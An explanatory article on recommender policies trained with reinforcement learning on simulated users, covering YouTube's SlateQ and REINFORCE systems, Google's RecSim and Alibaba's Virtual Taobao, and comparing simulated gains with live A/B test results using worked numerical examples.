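# Recommender policies trained on simulated users and tested in live A/B tests

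## Recommenders, simulated users and live tests

A recommender system is software that picks items for a person from a catalogue too large to look through, such as videos on YouTube, songs on Spotify or goods on Alibaba's Chinese shopping site Taobao. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick items, given the information it has about the user. Most policies rank items by the immediate response they are likely to get, such as a click or a few minutes of viewing. From about 2018, several companies tried policies that aim at the user's behaviour over a longer period. Training such a policy takes a very large number of trial recommendations, and some of the companies made these to user simulators, programs that stand in for users and return clicks, purchases or exits in response. They then ran experiments on real traffic to compare the new policies with the old ones.

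### Recommendation as a sequence of decisions

Engineers usually train far-sighted policies with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to raise a numerical score. They first have to restate recommendation as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a sequence of choices. *Reinforcement Learning based Recommender Systems* (Afsar, Crump and Far, 2021), a survey of 97 papers, lists the parts of this process: states, actions, rewards, transition probabilities and a discount factor.

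*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) applies these terms to a music feed. The state is the user's listening history so far, including likes and how much of each track the user played. The action is the next track. The reward is a tenth of the share of the track that the user listened to, plus 1 if the user likes it, so it lies between 0 and 1.1. The transition adds the track and the user's response to the history. Tracks that users search for themselves also go into the history, but they don't count as actions because the policy didn't choose them.

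The return is the sum of rewards over a session, with later rewards counted for less. It equals r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁, r₂, … are the rewards in order and γ is the discount factor, which Matveev and colleagues set to 0.9. If a listener likes and finishes the first track, drops the second halfway, and likes and finishes the third, the rewards are 1.1, 0.05 and 1.1, and the return is 1.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.81 × 1.1, or about 2.04. In this scheme a like is worth as much as ten complete listens. That rate is a design choice, and a different rate could change which policy is best.

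For any action in any state one can then ask what it is worth in the long run. The answer has two terms:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for action a in state s, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the user moves to state s′ next, and V(s′) is the expected return from s′ onward. When γ is 0, the second term disappears, and a policy that maximises the remaining R(s, a) is myopic. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) uses this equivalence to compare myopic and far-sighted policies on equal terms.

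A small invented example shows how immediate reward and long-term return can favor different choices. Suppose a video service can show a user a sensational clip or a documentary, and the reward is minutes watched. A clip gets 6 minutes on average, after which half of the users stay for another video. A documentary gets 5 minutes, after which 80% stay. For simplicity, suppose that a user who stays is in the same state as before. With discount factor γ, the return V from always showing clips satisfies V = 6 + γ × 0.5 × V, so V = 6 / (1 − 0.5γ). Similarly, always showing documentaries gives V = 5 / (1 − 0.8γ).

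| Discount factor γ | Return, always clips | Return, always documentaries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 8.3 |
| 0.9 | 10.9 | 17.9 |

The myopic policy shows the clip because its immediate reward is higher, at 6 against 5. When γ is above about 0.43, the documentary has the higher return, and at γ = 0.9 the myopic choice loses nearly 40% of the available discounted minutes. A higher return here means only more minutes. Optimising the return doesn't establish whether those minutes leave the user better off, which is a question about the choice of reward.

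### Logged data and simulated users

The result in that example depended entirely on the two staying rates, 50% and 80%. A real service has to estimate such rates for a huge catalogue and for users who differ from one another. The direct way is to try different recommendations on customers and see who stays. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2018) give the usual objections in *Virtual-Taobao*: reinforcement learning needs many interactions, and on a live shop these cost money, take days to months, and give customers a bad experience. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023), some of them at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, add in *KuaiSim* that an untrained policy draws poor responses from users, which then become the data for further training.

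Slow testing on real users is a problem even when it harms no one. Nan Jiang (2025), in *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL*, points out that a new recommendation policy often needs approval before it reaches users, and that getting a reinforcement-learning program to work at all commonly takes weeks or months of failed attempts, even in a fast simulator.

One substitute is logged data, which records what a running recommender showed and how real users responded. The policy running at the time is called the behaviour policy. Matveev and colleagues note that the log contains rewards only for the actions this policy took. One therefore cannot simply replay a new policy on the log.

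Statisticians solve part of this problem by reweighting the logged rewards. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) describes the basic estimator, which multiplies each logged reward by the new policy's probability of that action divided by the probability under the behaviour policy, the one that produced the logs, and then averages the results. Suppose the behaviour policy showed song A on 80 of 100 visits and got 8 plays, and showed song B on the other 20 and got 4 plays. A new policy would show A 20% of the time and B 80%. Each play of A gets a weight of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, and each play of B gets 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The estimate for the new policy is (8 × 0.25 + 4 × 4) / 100 = 0.18 plays per visit, compared with 0.12 under the behaviour policy.

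Most of that 18 comes from four plays of song B. Two more plays by chance would have pushed the estimate to 26. If the behaviour policy had never shown song B, the log would hold no evidence about it. In a simulation with 10,000 possible items, Douglas and colleagues found that 1,000 observations from a well-chosen behaviour policy were as informative as 100,000 from a uniformly random one. Estimates for a whole session are even less steady because the weights multiply. Ten recommendations in a row with a weight of 4 give the session a weight of about a million. Matveev and colleagues therefore multiply only a limited number of the weights when they train, which adds some bias but makes the estimate steadier.

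The other substitute is the user simulator, which can respond to any recommendation, including ones no real user has seen. In a hand-written simulator, the developer specifies the responses. *RecSim* (Mladenov and Hsu, 2019) is an open-source toolkit from Google for building simulators of this kind. The developer sets up a model of users (interests, satisfaction, a time budget), a model of items (topic, length, quality) and a rule for how users choose from a list. After each choice, another rule updates the user, whose interests or satisfaction may change. Mladenov and Hsu say they do not aim to reproduce every aspect of user behaviour with high fidelity. The toolkit lets a researcher isolate one feature of behaviour and see how an algorithm copes with it.

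A learned simulator bases its responses on logged data. Shi and colleagues fitted theirs to about 400 million records from Taobao. Many simulators combine learned and hand-made parts, as KuaiSim does. Its model of clicks and likes is learned from logs in a Kuaishou dataset. Its rule for when a user quits is hand-made: each simulated user starts with a stock of patience, which runs down faster when the recommendations are poor, and leaves when it falls below a threshold. The developer can change the starting stock, the speed and the threshold. These settings matter for far-sighted policies, because the difference between clips and documentaries in the earlier example was when users quit. A learned simulator also still has to extrapolate to situations that the behaviour policy never reached, because the logs don't cover them.

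Jiang's essay distinguishes two uses of simulators that people often conflate. Jiang's "digital twin" is a simulator accurate enough that engineers train a policy in it and deploy that same policy. A "vibe simulator" is a rough model that engineers use to check that the data collection, the learning algorithm and the evaluation work together, before they discard the simulated policy and train another on real data. Jiang doubts that digital twins are feasible for many problems that involve human psychology. The distinction also affects how to interpret live tests. If a policy trained in a simulator succeeds with customers, that is evidence that the simulator was good enough, at least for that policy. If engineers trained the live policy on real data, as Google did when it tested its SlateQ method on YouTube, success is evidence for the algorithm but provides very little evidence about the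 simulated users.

### Live A/B tests

In a live A/B test, a company randomly assigns real users to the new policy or the existing one and compares outcomes. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything except the policy, so a difference larger than chance would produce is an effect of the policy. Users normally keep the same assignment throughout the test. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) describes a search experiment on a large consumer platform in which each user kept the same ranking program in every session of the experiment.

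The company also has to choose a metric, such as purchases or viewing time per user. *Statistical Challenges in Online Controlled Experiments* (Larsen, Stallrich and colleagues, 2022) defines the estimated effect as the difference between the two group averages. Companies often report it as a percentage of the old policy's average, called the lift. The calculation assumes that one user's behaviour does not depend on which policy other users got. That is reasonable for people watching videos alone, but less so for drivers who compete for the same passengers.

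A policy can improve one metric in a live test while worsening another. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports live YouTube results that Google researchers published in 2019 for a policy trained on reweighted logs. One version of the reweighting raised viewing time by 0.85% but lowered the number of videos viewed by 0.16%. A simpler version raised that number by 0.53% and had no significant effect on viewing time.

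Gains of this size are normal but hard to detect. The usual safeguard is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that, if the experiment were repeated many times, 95% of such ranges would contain the true effect. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on improving live chatbots, states the common rule that a lift is statistically significant only if the interval excludes 0%.

Larsen and colleagues describe an imaginary shop where 5% of visitors buy something, for $25 on average, so the average visitor spends $1.25. A test needs about 16σ²/δ² users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true change of size δ, where σ is the standard deviation of spending per visitor. If σ is $6, detecting a 5% change, or 6.25 cents, takes about 147,456 users per group.

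If the shop runs a test of that size and the new policy brings in $1.2625 per visitor, the observed lift is 1%, or 1.25 cents. The standard error of the difference is 6 × √(2 / 147,456), about 2.2 cents, so the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, about 4.3 cents, either way. In percentages, it runs from roughly −2.5% to +4.5%. The result is consistent with a respectable improvement or a loss, and it doesn't show that the policy has no effect. Detecting a true 1% lift with the same reliability takes 25 times as many users, about 3.7 million per group. An observed 1% lift in a test that large would have an interval of about 0.3% to 1.7%.

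Running a test for longer brings in more users, but Larsen and colleagues advise against relying on this to fix small samples. A two-week test will miss a change in behaviour that takes three months to build up, however many people take part.

### The reality gap

Live tests are necessary because no simulator has perfect information about users. *Sim2Rec* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2023), by a team from Nanjing University and the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi, among others, uses the term "reality gap" for the discrepancy between how simulated users and real users respond. The term comes from robotics, where *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the reality gap, a difference between two environments, from the performance gap, the difference between one policy's return in the simulator and its return in the world.

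The clips and documentaries show why this distinction matters. Suppose the simulator is correct except that it has 80% of users staying after a documentary, when only 55% really do. At a discount factor of 0.9, the real return for documentaries is then 5 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.55), or 9.9, compared with 17.9 in the simulator. The return for clips is 10.9 in both. Switching from clips to documentaries would therefore raise the return by 64% in the simulator but lower it by 9% with real users. The reality gap is the same for both policies, but the performance gap for clips is zero. Training makes such failures more likely than chance would, because it searches for the policy with the highest score, and simulator errors can inflate scores. Simulator exploitation occurs when a policy's simulated gain comes from such errors and vanishes with real users.

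Zhao and colleagues observe that there is still little research on how to evaluate a simulator. Live tests are the obvious check, so the first question about the work at Taobao, YouTube, DiDi, Spotify and YouTube Music is whether the gains found with simulated users also appeared with real ones. Larsen and colleagues report that, in general, more than half of the ideas companies test bring no meaningful improvement, so it would not be surprising if the gains did not appear in live tests.

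The second question is whether anyone measured how the policies affected people over time. A long-term effect is a change in users' behaviour that builds up over weeks or months, or that persists after the company withdraws the policy. A preference shift is a change in what a user wants, caused by the recommendations. Clicks alone are poor evidence of a preference shift. If a user watches more documentaries in the month after a new policy launches, the user may have come to like them, or the policy may have shown the user more of them.

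## What YouTube's simulator was used for

In 2019 Google researchers published SlateQ, a far-sighted recommendation method. In the same paper, they reported that it beat a myopic policy with simulated users and YouTube's own myopic policy with real ones. They trained a separate policy for each experiment, and the one that YouTube's users saw had learned only from records of real people. The live test therefore did not show whether a policy trained on simulated users would work on YouTube.

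### Three roles for a simulator

The most demanding use of a simulator is Jiang's "digital twin", in which a company deploys the same policy it trained on simulated users. The simulated responses must therefore be realistic for any recommendation the policy might try during training, including odd ones that no real recommender has made.

A company can also use a simulator to choose among methods. Engineers run several learning algorithms on simulated users, keep the one that does best, and train it from scratch on real data. The simulator only has to rank the methods correctly. If it shows gains of 10% and 4% for two methods whose real gains would be 1% and 0.4%, the engineers still pick the better one.

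The same simulator would be badly wrong in the third role, forecasting a live result, because its gains are ten times too large. A forecast can help a company decide which live tests are worth running. *Simulations in Recommender Systems* (Bernardi, Batra and Bruscantini, 2021), from the travel site Booking.com, says that developers need to estimate the impact of changes and that simulations can speed this up. Google's *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (2024) applies the idea to YouTube Music.

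### How SlateQ values a page of videos

YouTube's homepage shows many videos at once, in a list that researchers call a slate. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose a slate of 10 videos from 1,000 candidates, even ignoring their order. A program that treats every slate as a separate action can't try them all or search through them in the tens of milliseconds that a live service allows.

SlateQ gets around this by valuing videos individually, which relies on two assumptions. The first is that the user picks at most one item from a slate, with picking nothing counted as picking a "null" item that is on every slate. The second is that the reward and the user's next state depend only on the item picked. The first assumption suits YouTube, where people play one video at a time and a return to the homepage counts as a new decision. The second is more of a simplification because, as Ie and colleagues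 acknowledge, a thumbnail that someone passes over today might make them curious tomorrow.

If both assumptions hold, the expected reward of a slate is the average of its items' rewards, weighted by the probability that the user picks each one. The same goes for the probability of each next state. Substituting both averages into the equation for long-run value gives

Q(s, A) = Σ P(i | s, A) × Q(s, i)

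where the sum runs over the items i on slate A, P(i | s, A) is the probability that a user in state s picks item i, and Q(s, i) is the long-term value once the user has picked it. The program therefore has to learn only one value per item, plus a model of how users choose. Most recommenders already have such a model, because they predict clicks.

In a small example from Ie and colleagues, item a has an appeal of 2 and a long-term value of 0.8. Items b₁ and b₂ each have an appeal of 1 and a value of 1, and the null item has an appeal of 1 and a value of 0. The probability that a user picks an item is its appeal divided by the slate's total appeal, including the null item. A slate of a and b₁ is worth 2/4 × 0.8 + 1/4 × 1 = 0.65, while a slate of b₁ and b₂ is worth 1/3 + 1/3, or about 0.67. The better slate leaves out the most appealing item, because a takes clicks away from more valuable items.

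Linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, can find the best slate exactly. Top-k takes less computation: it multiplies each item's appeal by its value and picks the k items with the highest products. In the example it puts item a on the slate, since 2 × 0.8 is more than 1 × 1, for a result of 0.65. Greedy construction adds items one at a time and recalculates the scores after each addition. It makes the same mistake here, though it often does better than top-k.

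The program learns item values from experience. Suppose a user in state s picks item i, which brings reward r, and on the next visit is in state s′ and sees slate A′. The program moves its estimate of Q(s, i) towards r + γ Σ P(j | s′, A′) Q(s′, j), the reward plus the discounted value of the next slate. If A′ is the slate that the running policy showed, the method is SARSA, which estimates long-term value under that policy. Recommending the slates with the highest estimates then improves on the policy by one step, and engineers can repeat the process with new data. Q-learning instead replaces A′ with the best slate according to the current estimates. It aims directly at the optimal policy but has to search for the best slate repeatedly during training.

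### The simulated viewers

Ie and colleagues tested these variants on simulated users whose behaviour they had written by hand. In *SLATEQ*, a shorter version of the paper, Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019) explain that most public datasets are static and don't suit repeated interaction. They add that simulation is useful even when live tests are possible, partly because outside influences can distort live results.

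Each simulated video has one of 20 topics, a quality score and a fixed length of 4 time units. Six topics have average quality between 0 and 3, and the other 14 have average quality between −3 and 0. Each user has an interest in every topic, from −1 to 1. At each step the simulator draws 10 videos, and the policy shows the user three. The user's choice depends on interest alone, because users learn a video's quality only after watching it. The policy is given both quality and interests, which makes the task easier than it would be on YouTube.

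What the policy can't see is the user's time budget. Every user starts with 200 units, and the session ends when they run out. An unsuccessful slate costs half a unit. Watching a video costs its 4 units minus a bonus of about 1.06 times its quality, so a video of quality 1 costs about 2.9 units and one of quality −1 costs about 5.1. Someone who watched only the better kind would get through 68 videos, compared with about 40 of the worse kind. (Watching also nudges the user's interest in the topic.)

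Planning ahead helps mainly because of this rule. All videos are equally long, so a myopic policy shows the ones that the user is most likely to pick. A far-sighted policy gives up some of those picks for higher quality and a longer session. Ie and colleagues say they adopted the rule so that far-sighted policies could have a positive effect on engagement. The simulation was therefore built to allow a gain from planning ahead, and the experiments tested whether SlateQ could find it.

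### What the simulations found

Ie and colleagues evaluated each policy on 5,000 simulated users. They also ran a version in which users chose according to a cascade model, which differs from the way SlateQ assumed users choose. These users looked down the slate from the top, paid less attention to each lower position, and stopped at the first video they picked. The table gives average returns for some of the policies.

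| Policy | Users choose as SlateQ assumes | Users follow the cascade model |
|---|---|---|
| Random slates | 159.2 | 159.9 |
| Myopic, top-k | 166.3 | 163.6 |
| SARSA, top-k (SARSA-TS) | 168.4 | 166.8 |
| Q-learning, top-k in training and use | 168.4 | 166.5 |
| Q-learning, exact slates in training and use | 174.6 | 167.6 |

When the simulated users chose as assumed, the best variant's return was 5.0% above the myopic policy's, and SARSA-TS's was 1.3% above it. These gains are modest. Ie and colleagues say that another Q-learning variant, with a return of 173.8, offers a "105.6% greater improvement" than the myopic policy, but that figure compares the two policies' gains over random slates, 9.17% and 4.46%. The variant's return is 4.5% higher than the myopic policy's.

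How slates were built mattered at least as much as optimizing for long-term value. Replacing top-k with greedy construction raised SARSA's return from 168.4 to 172.1, a larger gain than switching from the myopic policy to SARSA-TS. The same change did not improve the myopic policy.

In another experiment, Ie and colleagues tested the central idea of valuing items separately by comparing SARSA with ordinary Q-learning that treated each slate as one action. Even this small problem had 1,140 possible slates of topics. The whole-slate method scored 164.2, against 170.7 for SARSA and 160.6 for random slates, and took about six times as long to train as SARSA. It found slightly higher-quality videos but matched them to users' interests less well. This is a good use of a simulator for choosing among algorithms, since the whole-slate method has to learn a separate value for every combination and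 would do even worse on a real catalogue.

The evidence on robustness is weaker. Under the cascade model, every far-sighted policy still beat the myopic one. SARSA and the matching Q-learning variant had earlier tied with a return of 168.4, but SARSA now scored slightly higher, 166.8 against 166.5. Ie and colleagues suggest that Q-learning loses more return because it exploits the incorrect choice model during training. That is plausible, but a difference of 0.3 is small compared with other variation in these experiments. The random policy, which involves no training, scored 159.2 in one experiment and 160.6 in another with the same stated settings. Q-learning with exact slates also remained ahead of SARSA.

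The cascade test changed only how simulated users picked from a slate. It kept the rule linking quality to session length, which produces most of the benefit of planning ahead. The test therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if real users responded to quality differently.

### The live test

YouTube's recommender picks hundreds of candidate videos from a corpus of roughly 100 million, then ranks them using a combination of predictions, including clicks and the engagement expected from the next video. For the live test, Google's engineers replaced that engagement prediction with SlateQ's estimate of long-term value and left the rest of the system unchanged. The new network had the same structure and inputs as the old one, so the test largely isolated the effect of changing the objective.

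Training used logged pairs of consecutive homepage visits by real users, and no simulated users. Each example recorded the user's state, the slate, the clicks and the immediate engagement, along with the state and slate at the next visit. Following the SARSA rule above, the training target for a clicked video was the immediate engagement plus the estimated value of the next slate, with each video in that slate weighted by its predicted chance of a click.

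Real visits also come at irregular intervals, unlike the steps of the simulation. The engineers therefore discounted rewards by elapsed time. If two visits are t apart, the later reward counts γ^(t/c) as much as the earlier one, where c sets the time scale. If c were one day, a reward three days later would have a weight of γ³. They also capped each user's history at a fixed number of days.

The engineers gave the SARSA-TS policy to a small fraction of users for three weeks and compared them with users who had YouTube's highly optimised myopic ranker. Aggregate engagement time was higher under the new policy throughout the test, and the differences were statistically significant. Ie and colleagues give no overall figure, but their chart of the daily gains has a scale from 0.2% to 1.2%. Most engagement came from the top three positions, and under the new policy more came from videos near the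 top of the page. This is good evidence that SlateQ can increase the time people spend on YouTube, but Ie and colleagues did not report whether users were more satisfied.

### What the simulation deserves credit for

The simulation helped choose a method by showing that valuing items separately worked and that a form of SlateQ that needs little compute could beat a myopic policy. But the simulation results didn't determine which policy went live. The live policy, SARSA-TS, had only about a quarter of the best variant's lead over the myopic policy in simulation, but it fitted the existing training system and didn't require solving a linear program for each visitor. Ie and colleagues did not report a live test of the greedy or Q-learning variants, so their work doesn't show whether the methods would rank in the same order on YouTube.

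The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the live result, but any match in size would be a coincidence. SARSA-TS gained 1.3% in simulation, and the live gains were around 1% or less. The simulated figure depended on settings that nobody had fitted to YouTube's users. Changing only the choice model raised it to 2.0%, and without the quality bonus there would have been little reason to look ahead at all. The simulation also measured engagement as time within a single session with an invented time budget, while the live test measured real time over three weeks.

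Even the correct sign is limited evidence, because it comes from one live comparison and the simulator's rules made a positive result likely. The live test is more informative about real users than the simulation, because it showed that YouTube's myopic ranker was missing some long-term engagement.

SlateQ's simulated users ran on an early form of RecSim, which Google released later in 2019. In the full paper on RecSim, Ie, Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues (2019) write that they "do not expect policies learned in simulation to be deployed in live systems". They intended RecSim for comparing algorithms and finding flaws before a live test exposes users to them. When Mladenov and Hsu announced the release, they left open the possibility of transferring policies to real systems in certain cases, and they planned tools for fitting simulated users to usage logs.

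In another RecSim experiment, Hsu and colleagues compared algorithms that had to discover users' interests through trial and error. The ranking depended on how strongly a user's interest in a topic affected clicks. When interest had little influence, a simple form of Q-learning got a click rate of 8.2%, below the 9.6% of a greedy policy that knew only the average user's tastes. When interest mattered more, Q-learning got 20.2% and the greedy policy 17.6%. An engineer choosing between the methods would need real data to know which setting was closer to reality.

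RecSim was better suited to diagnosing a problem with a learning algorithm. *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (2019) models satisfaction as a single hidden number between 0 and 1, which rises slowly with high-quality content and falls slowly with attention-grabbing content. Each recommendation changes it so little that the effect is hard to detect through the noise with ordinary reinforcement learning. Ie, Hsu and colleagues report that holding the type of recommendation constant for several steps fixed most of this, and the resulting policies did almost as well as if satisfaction were visible. The finding depends on real satisfaction changing slowly, but not on simulated users being realistic in every respect.

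### YouTube's REINFORCE recommender

YouTube had already deployed another reinforcement-learning system that relied even less on simulation. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a policy that chooses candidates from millions of videos for a separate ranker to score. The paper calls realistic simulated data "non-viable" because of the complex dynamics of recommendation. *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021) supports this view, arguing that realistic models of users are at least as hard to build as good recommenders. Its simulated users are deliberately extreme cases, used to probe a recommender's range of behaviour.

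The REINFORCE algorithm raises the probability of actions in proportion to the return that followed them. In logged data, videos that the behaviour policy showed often have more chances to earn a return, so the new policy becomes biased towards them. Chen and colleagues correct for this by weighting each update by the usual ratio of the new policy's probability to the behaviour policy's. Several recommenders had produced the logs, some of them outside the team's control, so the team trained part of the network to estimate the behaviour policy's probabilities.

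YouTube tested the correction on a toy problem with ten items and no user state. Item 1 earns a reward of 1, item 2 earns 2, and so on up to 10. The behaviour policy prefers the worst items and shows item 1 ten times as often as item 10. Without the correction, REINFORCE settles on probabilities proportional to each item's reward times how often the behaviour policy showed it. Items 1 and 10 then both get a probability of 10/220, and the average reward is 5.5, the same as choosing at random. With the correction, the policy learns to choose item 10 and earns 10.

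The second toy problem had two places to fill. One item earned 10, another 9 and the other eight earned 1 each. The standard correction put nearly all the probability on the best item, which is right for a single recommendation but wastes the second place. Chen and colleagues' top-K correction multiplies each update by a further K(1 − π)^(K−1), where K is the number of places and π is the policy's current probability of the item. With 16 places, the multiplier is about 13.8 for an item at 1% and 0.56 for one at 20%. Updates therefore raise an item's probability strongly until it is likely to appear on the page, then weaken, which leaves room for other items. In the toy problem, this gave the two good items roughly 60% and 40% of the probability, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*. The derivation, like SlateQ's, assumes that the user interacts with at most one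 item on the page.

YouTube's simulations checked the mathematics in cases where the right answer was known. They did not model sessions or users leaving. The deployed policy trained continuously on YouTube's logged feedback, usually less than a day old, with returns covering 4 to 10 hours of activity.

The toy problems could have forecast little of the live results. The standard correction nearly doubled the average reward in the toy problem, but on YouTube it raised only the number of videos viewed and had no significant effect on viewing time. The mechanism did carry over to YouTube, where the share of nominations going to videos outside the most-nominated ones increased nearly threefold, as one would expect if the uncorrected policy had been copying the old one. Adding the top-K correction then raised viewing time by 0.85%.

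Chen and colleagues also used live traffic to tune the system. Compared with the production setting of K = 16, viewing time was 0.66% lower with K = 1, 0.35% lower with K = 2 and about the same with K = 32. In a later test, K = 8 increased it by 0.15%. The team had capped the correction weights at about 20 to stop a few lucky clicks from dominating, and raising the cap to about 148 reduced viewing time by 0.52%. The ten-item simulation couldn't have supplied any of these numbers. They can't be added into one total gain, because YouTube adopted each improvement before testing the next.

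The approach has spread, but still without a simulator. Matveev and colleagues used it for a music recommender and trained the policy entirely on logged sessions.

### A later ranker that learned from live traffic

In a newer YouTube system, the policy learned from its own recommendations. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a small network, with around 10,000 parameters, that combines predictions about clicks and viewing into a single ranking aimed at long-term satisfaction. YouTube launched it first on the page where people watch videos, then on the homepage and in Shorts, its short-video feed.

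Wu and colleagues describe no user simulator. Each version of the model learns from around 1% of real traffic, so the team can train several versions side by side and compare them on real people. Most companies can't choose among methods this way, but 1% of YouTube's audience is still a very large number of users. The team also occasionally moves random candidates to the top of the page. The responses provide evidence, missing from ordinary logs, of how people react to videos that the current policy would not have put there.

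The first version replaced a hand-designed formula and raised YouTube's measure of long-term satisfaction by 0.21% (95% interval 0.04% to 0.38%). Adding a cascade model, in which users look down the list and may click, continue or leave at each video, then raised the measure by a further 0.66%. SlateQ's simulations had treated the cascade as a deviation that the method could tolerate. YouTube's live result suggests that the cascade was worth modelling directly, although the two systems differ.

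Wu and colleagues also tested what happens when a user leaves a page without clicking. People often come back to YouTube through the homepage or a search, though a model of a single page might count leaving as the end of the session, with no further reward. The new ranker therefore values a click by how much it adds to what the user would have done anyway. Removing this adjustment raised engagement from the watch page's own recommendations by 0.2% but lowered the measure for YouTube as a whole by 0.46%. SlateQ's simulated users had only one list to choose from, and a simulator like that would have scored the worse policy as an improvement, however accurately it reproduced behavior on that page.

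## Virtual Taobao: a store's customers learned from its records

A year before Google released RecSim, Shi and colleagues, from Nanjing University and Alibaba, deployed a policy that had learned only from simulated users, which RecSim's developers did not expect. They fitted a simulator called Virtual Taobao to records of Taobao's customers and used it to train a policy for product search. In live A/B tests, customers bought more under this policy than under two others that had learned directly from the same records.

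### The search task

When a customer searches on Taobao, the search engine ranks the related products and shows a page of them. The customer then buys something, turns to the next page or leaves. The site has billions of products and the engine must respond within milliseconds, so the policy chooses a vector, a short list of numbers that controls the ranking, instead of choosing products one at a time. In the version of the simulator that the team later made public, the vector has 27 numbers, which are weights on product attributes such as price and sales volume. The engine multiplies each product's attributes by the weights, adds up the results and shows the ten products with the highest totals.

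The policy earns a reward of 1 when a customer buys something and 0 otherwise. Its state consists of the customer's features and request. If the customer turns the page, the state stays the same. If the customer buys or leaves, the simulator draws a new customer at random. The policy can therefore affect what the current customer does on this page and later ones, but not who comes next.

Shi and colleagues also treat the customer as a decision-maker. The customer's state contains their features and request, the policy's vector of ranking weights, and the page number, but no products. A simulated customer responds directly to the weights, whereas a real customer sees only the products that the weights bring to the top of the page.

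To learn how customers respond to many different vectors, the team collected its 400 million records by running a random policy in one group of a live A/B test. The random policy also kept the choice of vector independent of the customer. Taobao's normal engine might have given certain vectors mostly to keen buyers, and a simulator fitted to its records could then have attributed their enthusiasm to the vectors.

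Collecting the data for Virtual Taobao required showing random rankings to real customers. In the version of their paper published at the 2019 AAAI conference, Shi and colleagues describe Virtual Taobao as having "zero physical sampling cost", which is true of training a policy in the simulator but not of collecting that data.

### GAN-SD: generating the customers

The simulator first has to produce customers and requests in realistic proportions. Shi and colleagues started from a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two neural networks with opposite goals. The generator G turns random noise z into an invented customer G(z). The discriminator D estimates the probability that a customer is real. Training adjusts D to maximise

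E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where x is a real customer and E stands for the average. The expression is high when D is close to 1 for real customers and close to 0 for invented ones. Training also adjusts G to raise D(G(z)), so that the invented customers become harder to tell from real ones.

The team found that an ordinary GAN mostly generates the commonest kinds of customer. A policy trained on those alone would get no practice with anyone else. GAN-SD (GAN for simulating distributions) therefore adds two terms to the generator's objective:

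E[D(G(z)) + α H(V(G(z))) − β KL(V(G(z)) ‖ V(x))]

V is the customer's type. H is the entropy, which is high when the generated customers are spread evenly across types. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the generated mix of types is from the real mix and is zero when they match. The team set both α and β to 1.

Suppose real customers fall into three types, in proportions of 50%, 30% and 20%. A generator that produces them in proportions of 90%, 10% and 0% has an entropy of 0.33 and a divergence of 0.42, so the added terms contribute 0.33 − 0.42 = −0.09 to its score. A generator that matches the real mix has an entropy of 1.03 and a divergence of zero, so the terms contribute 1.03.

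With equal weights, however, the sum of the added terms is highest when each type's share is proportional to the square root of its real share. In this example, that means about 42%, 32% and 26%, for a contribution of 1.06. On their own, the two terms would make rare customers too common, and only the discriminator pushes the generator back towards the true proportions.

### MAIL: generating their behaviour

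The simulator then needs a rule for how each customer responds to a vector. The simplest method is behaviour cloning, which trains a model to predict the recorded action from the recorded state. Its errors tend to accumulate over a sequence, because each wrong action leads to a state that the records cover less well.

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon proposed in 2016, applies the idea of a GAN to behaviour. A discriminator learns to tell simulated sequences of states and actions from recorded ones. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then uses the discriminator's output as the reward to train the imitator to produce sequences that resemble the recorded ones as a whole.

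GAIL trains a single decision-maker in a fixed environment. For a Taobao customer, the environment is the search engine, which the team intended to change. MAIL (multi-agent adversarial imitation learning) therefore trains an imitation customer and an imitation search engine together, in repeated rounds:

1. GAN-SD supplies a customer with a request. The imitation engine picks a vector, and the imitation customer buys, turns the page or leaves, until the interaction ends.
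2. After a batch of these interactions, training adjusts the discriminator to separate them better from the recorded ones.
3. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts both imitations to make the separation harder.

Training the two imitations in turn would require searching a very large space of combinations. MAIL avoids this by training them together as one policy, which takes in the customer's features, the request and the page number and returns the customer's action. They can be combined this way because the engine's vector depends only on the customer's features and request.

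When training ends, the team keeps the imitation customer and discards the imitation engine, and any new search policy can take the engine's place. A customer model trained alongside a changing engine should plausibly cope better with an unfamiliar one, but its responses to unfamiliar vectors are still guesses because the discriminator can only compare interactions with the records. MAIL also doesn't account for influences on customers that the records leave out. DEMER, a later extension of MAIL, tries to model them.

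### The action norm constraint

Shi and colleagues noticed that Virtual Taobao matched the real site best when the policy under test resembled the one that had produced the records. A powerful reinforcement-learning algorithm could easily exploit the simulator's errors. But a policy that stays very close to the old one can't improve on it much, so the team had to balance the simulator's accuracy against room for improvement.

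The obvious way to do this is to penalise a policy for departing from the behaviour policy. The team wanted a method that would work even when that policy was unavailable. Most vectors in the records had a small norm, or length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. The action norm constraint therefore reduces the reward for long vectors:

r′ = r / (1 + ρ × max(‖a‖ − μ, 0))

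r is the original reward, ‖a‖ is the norm of the vector a, μ is the largest norm that carries no penalty, and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. The team used ρ = 1 and μ = 0.01.

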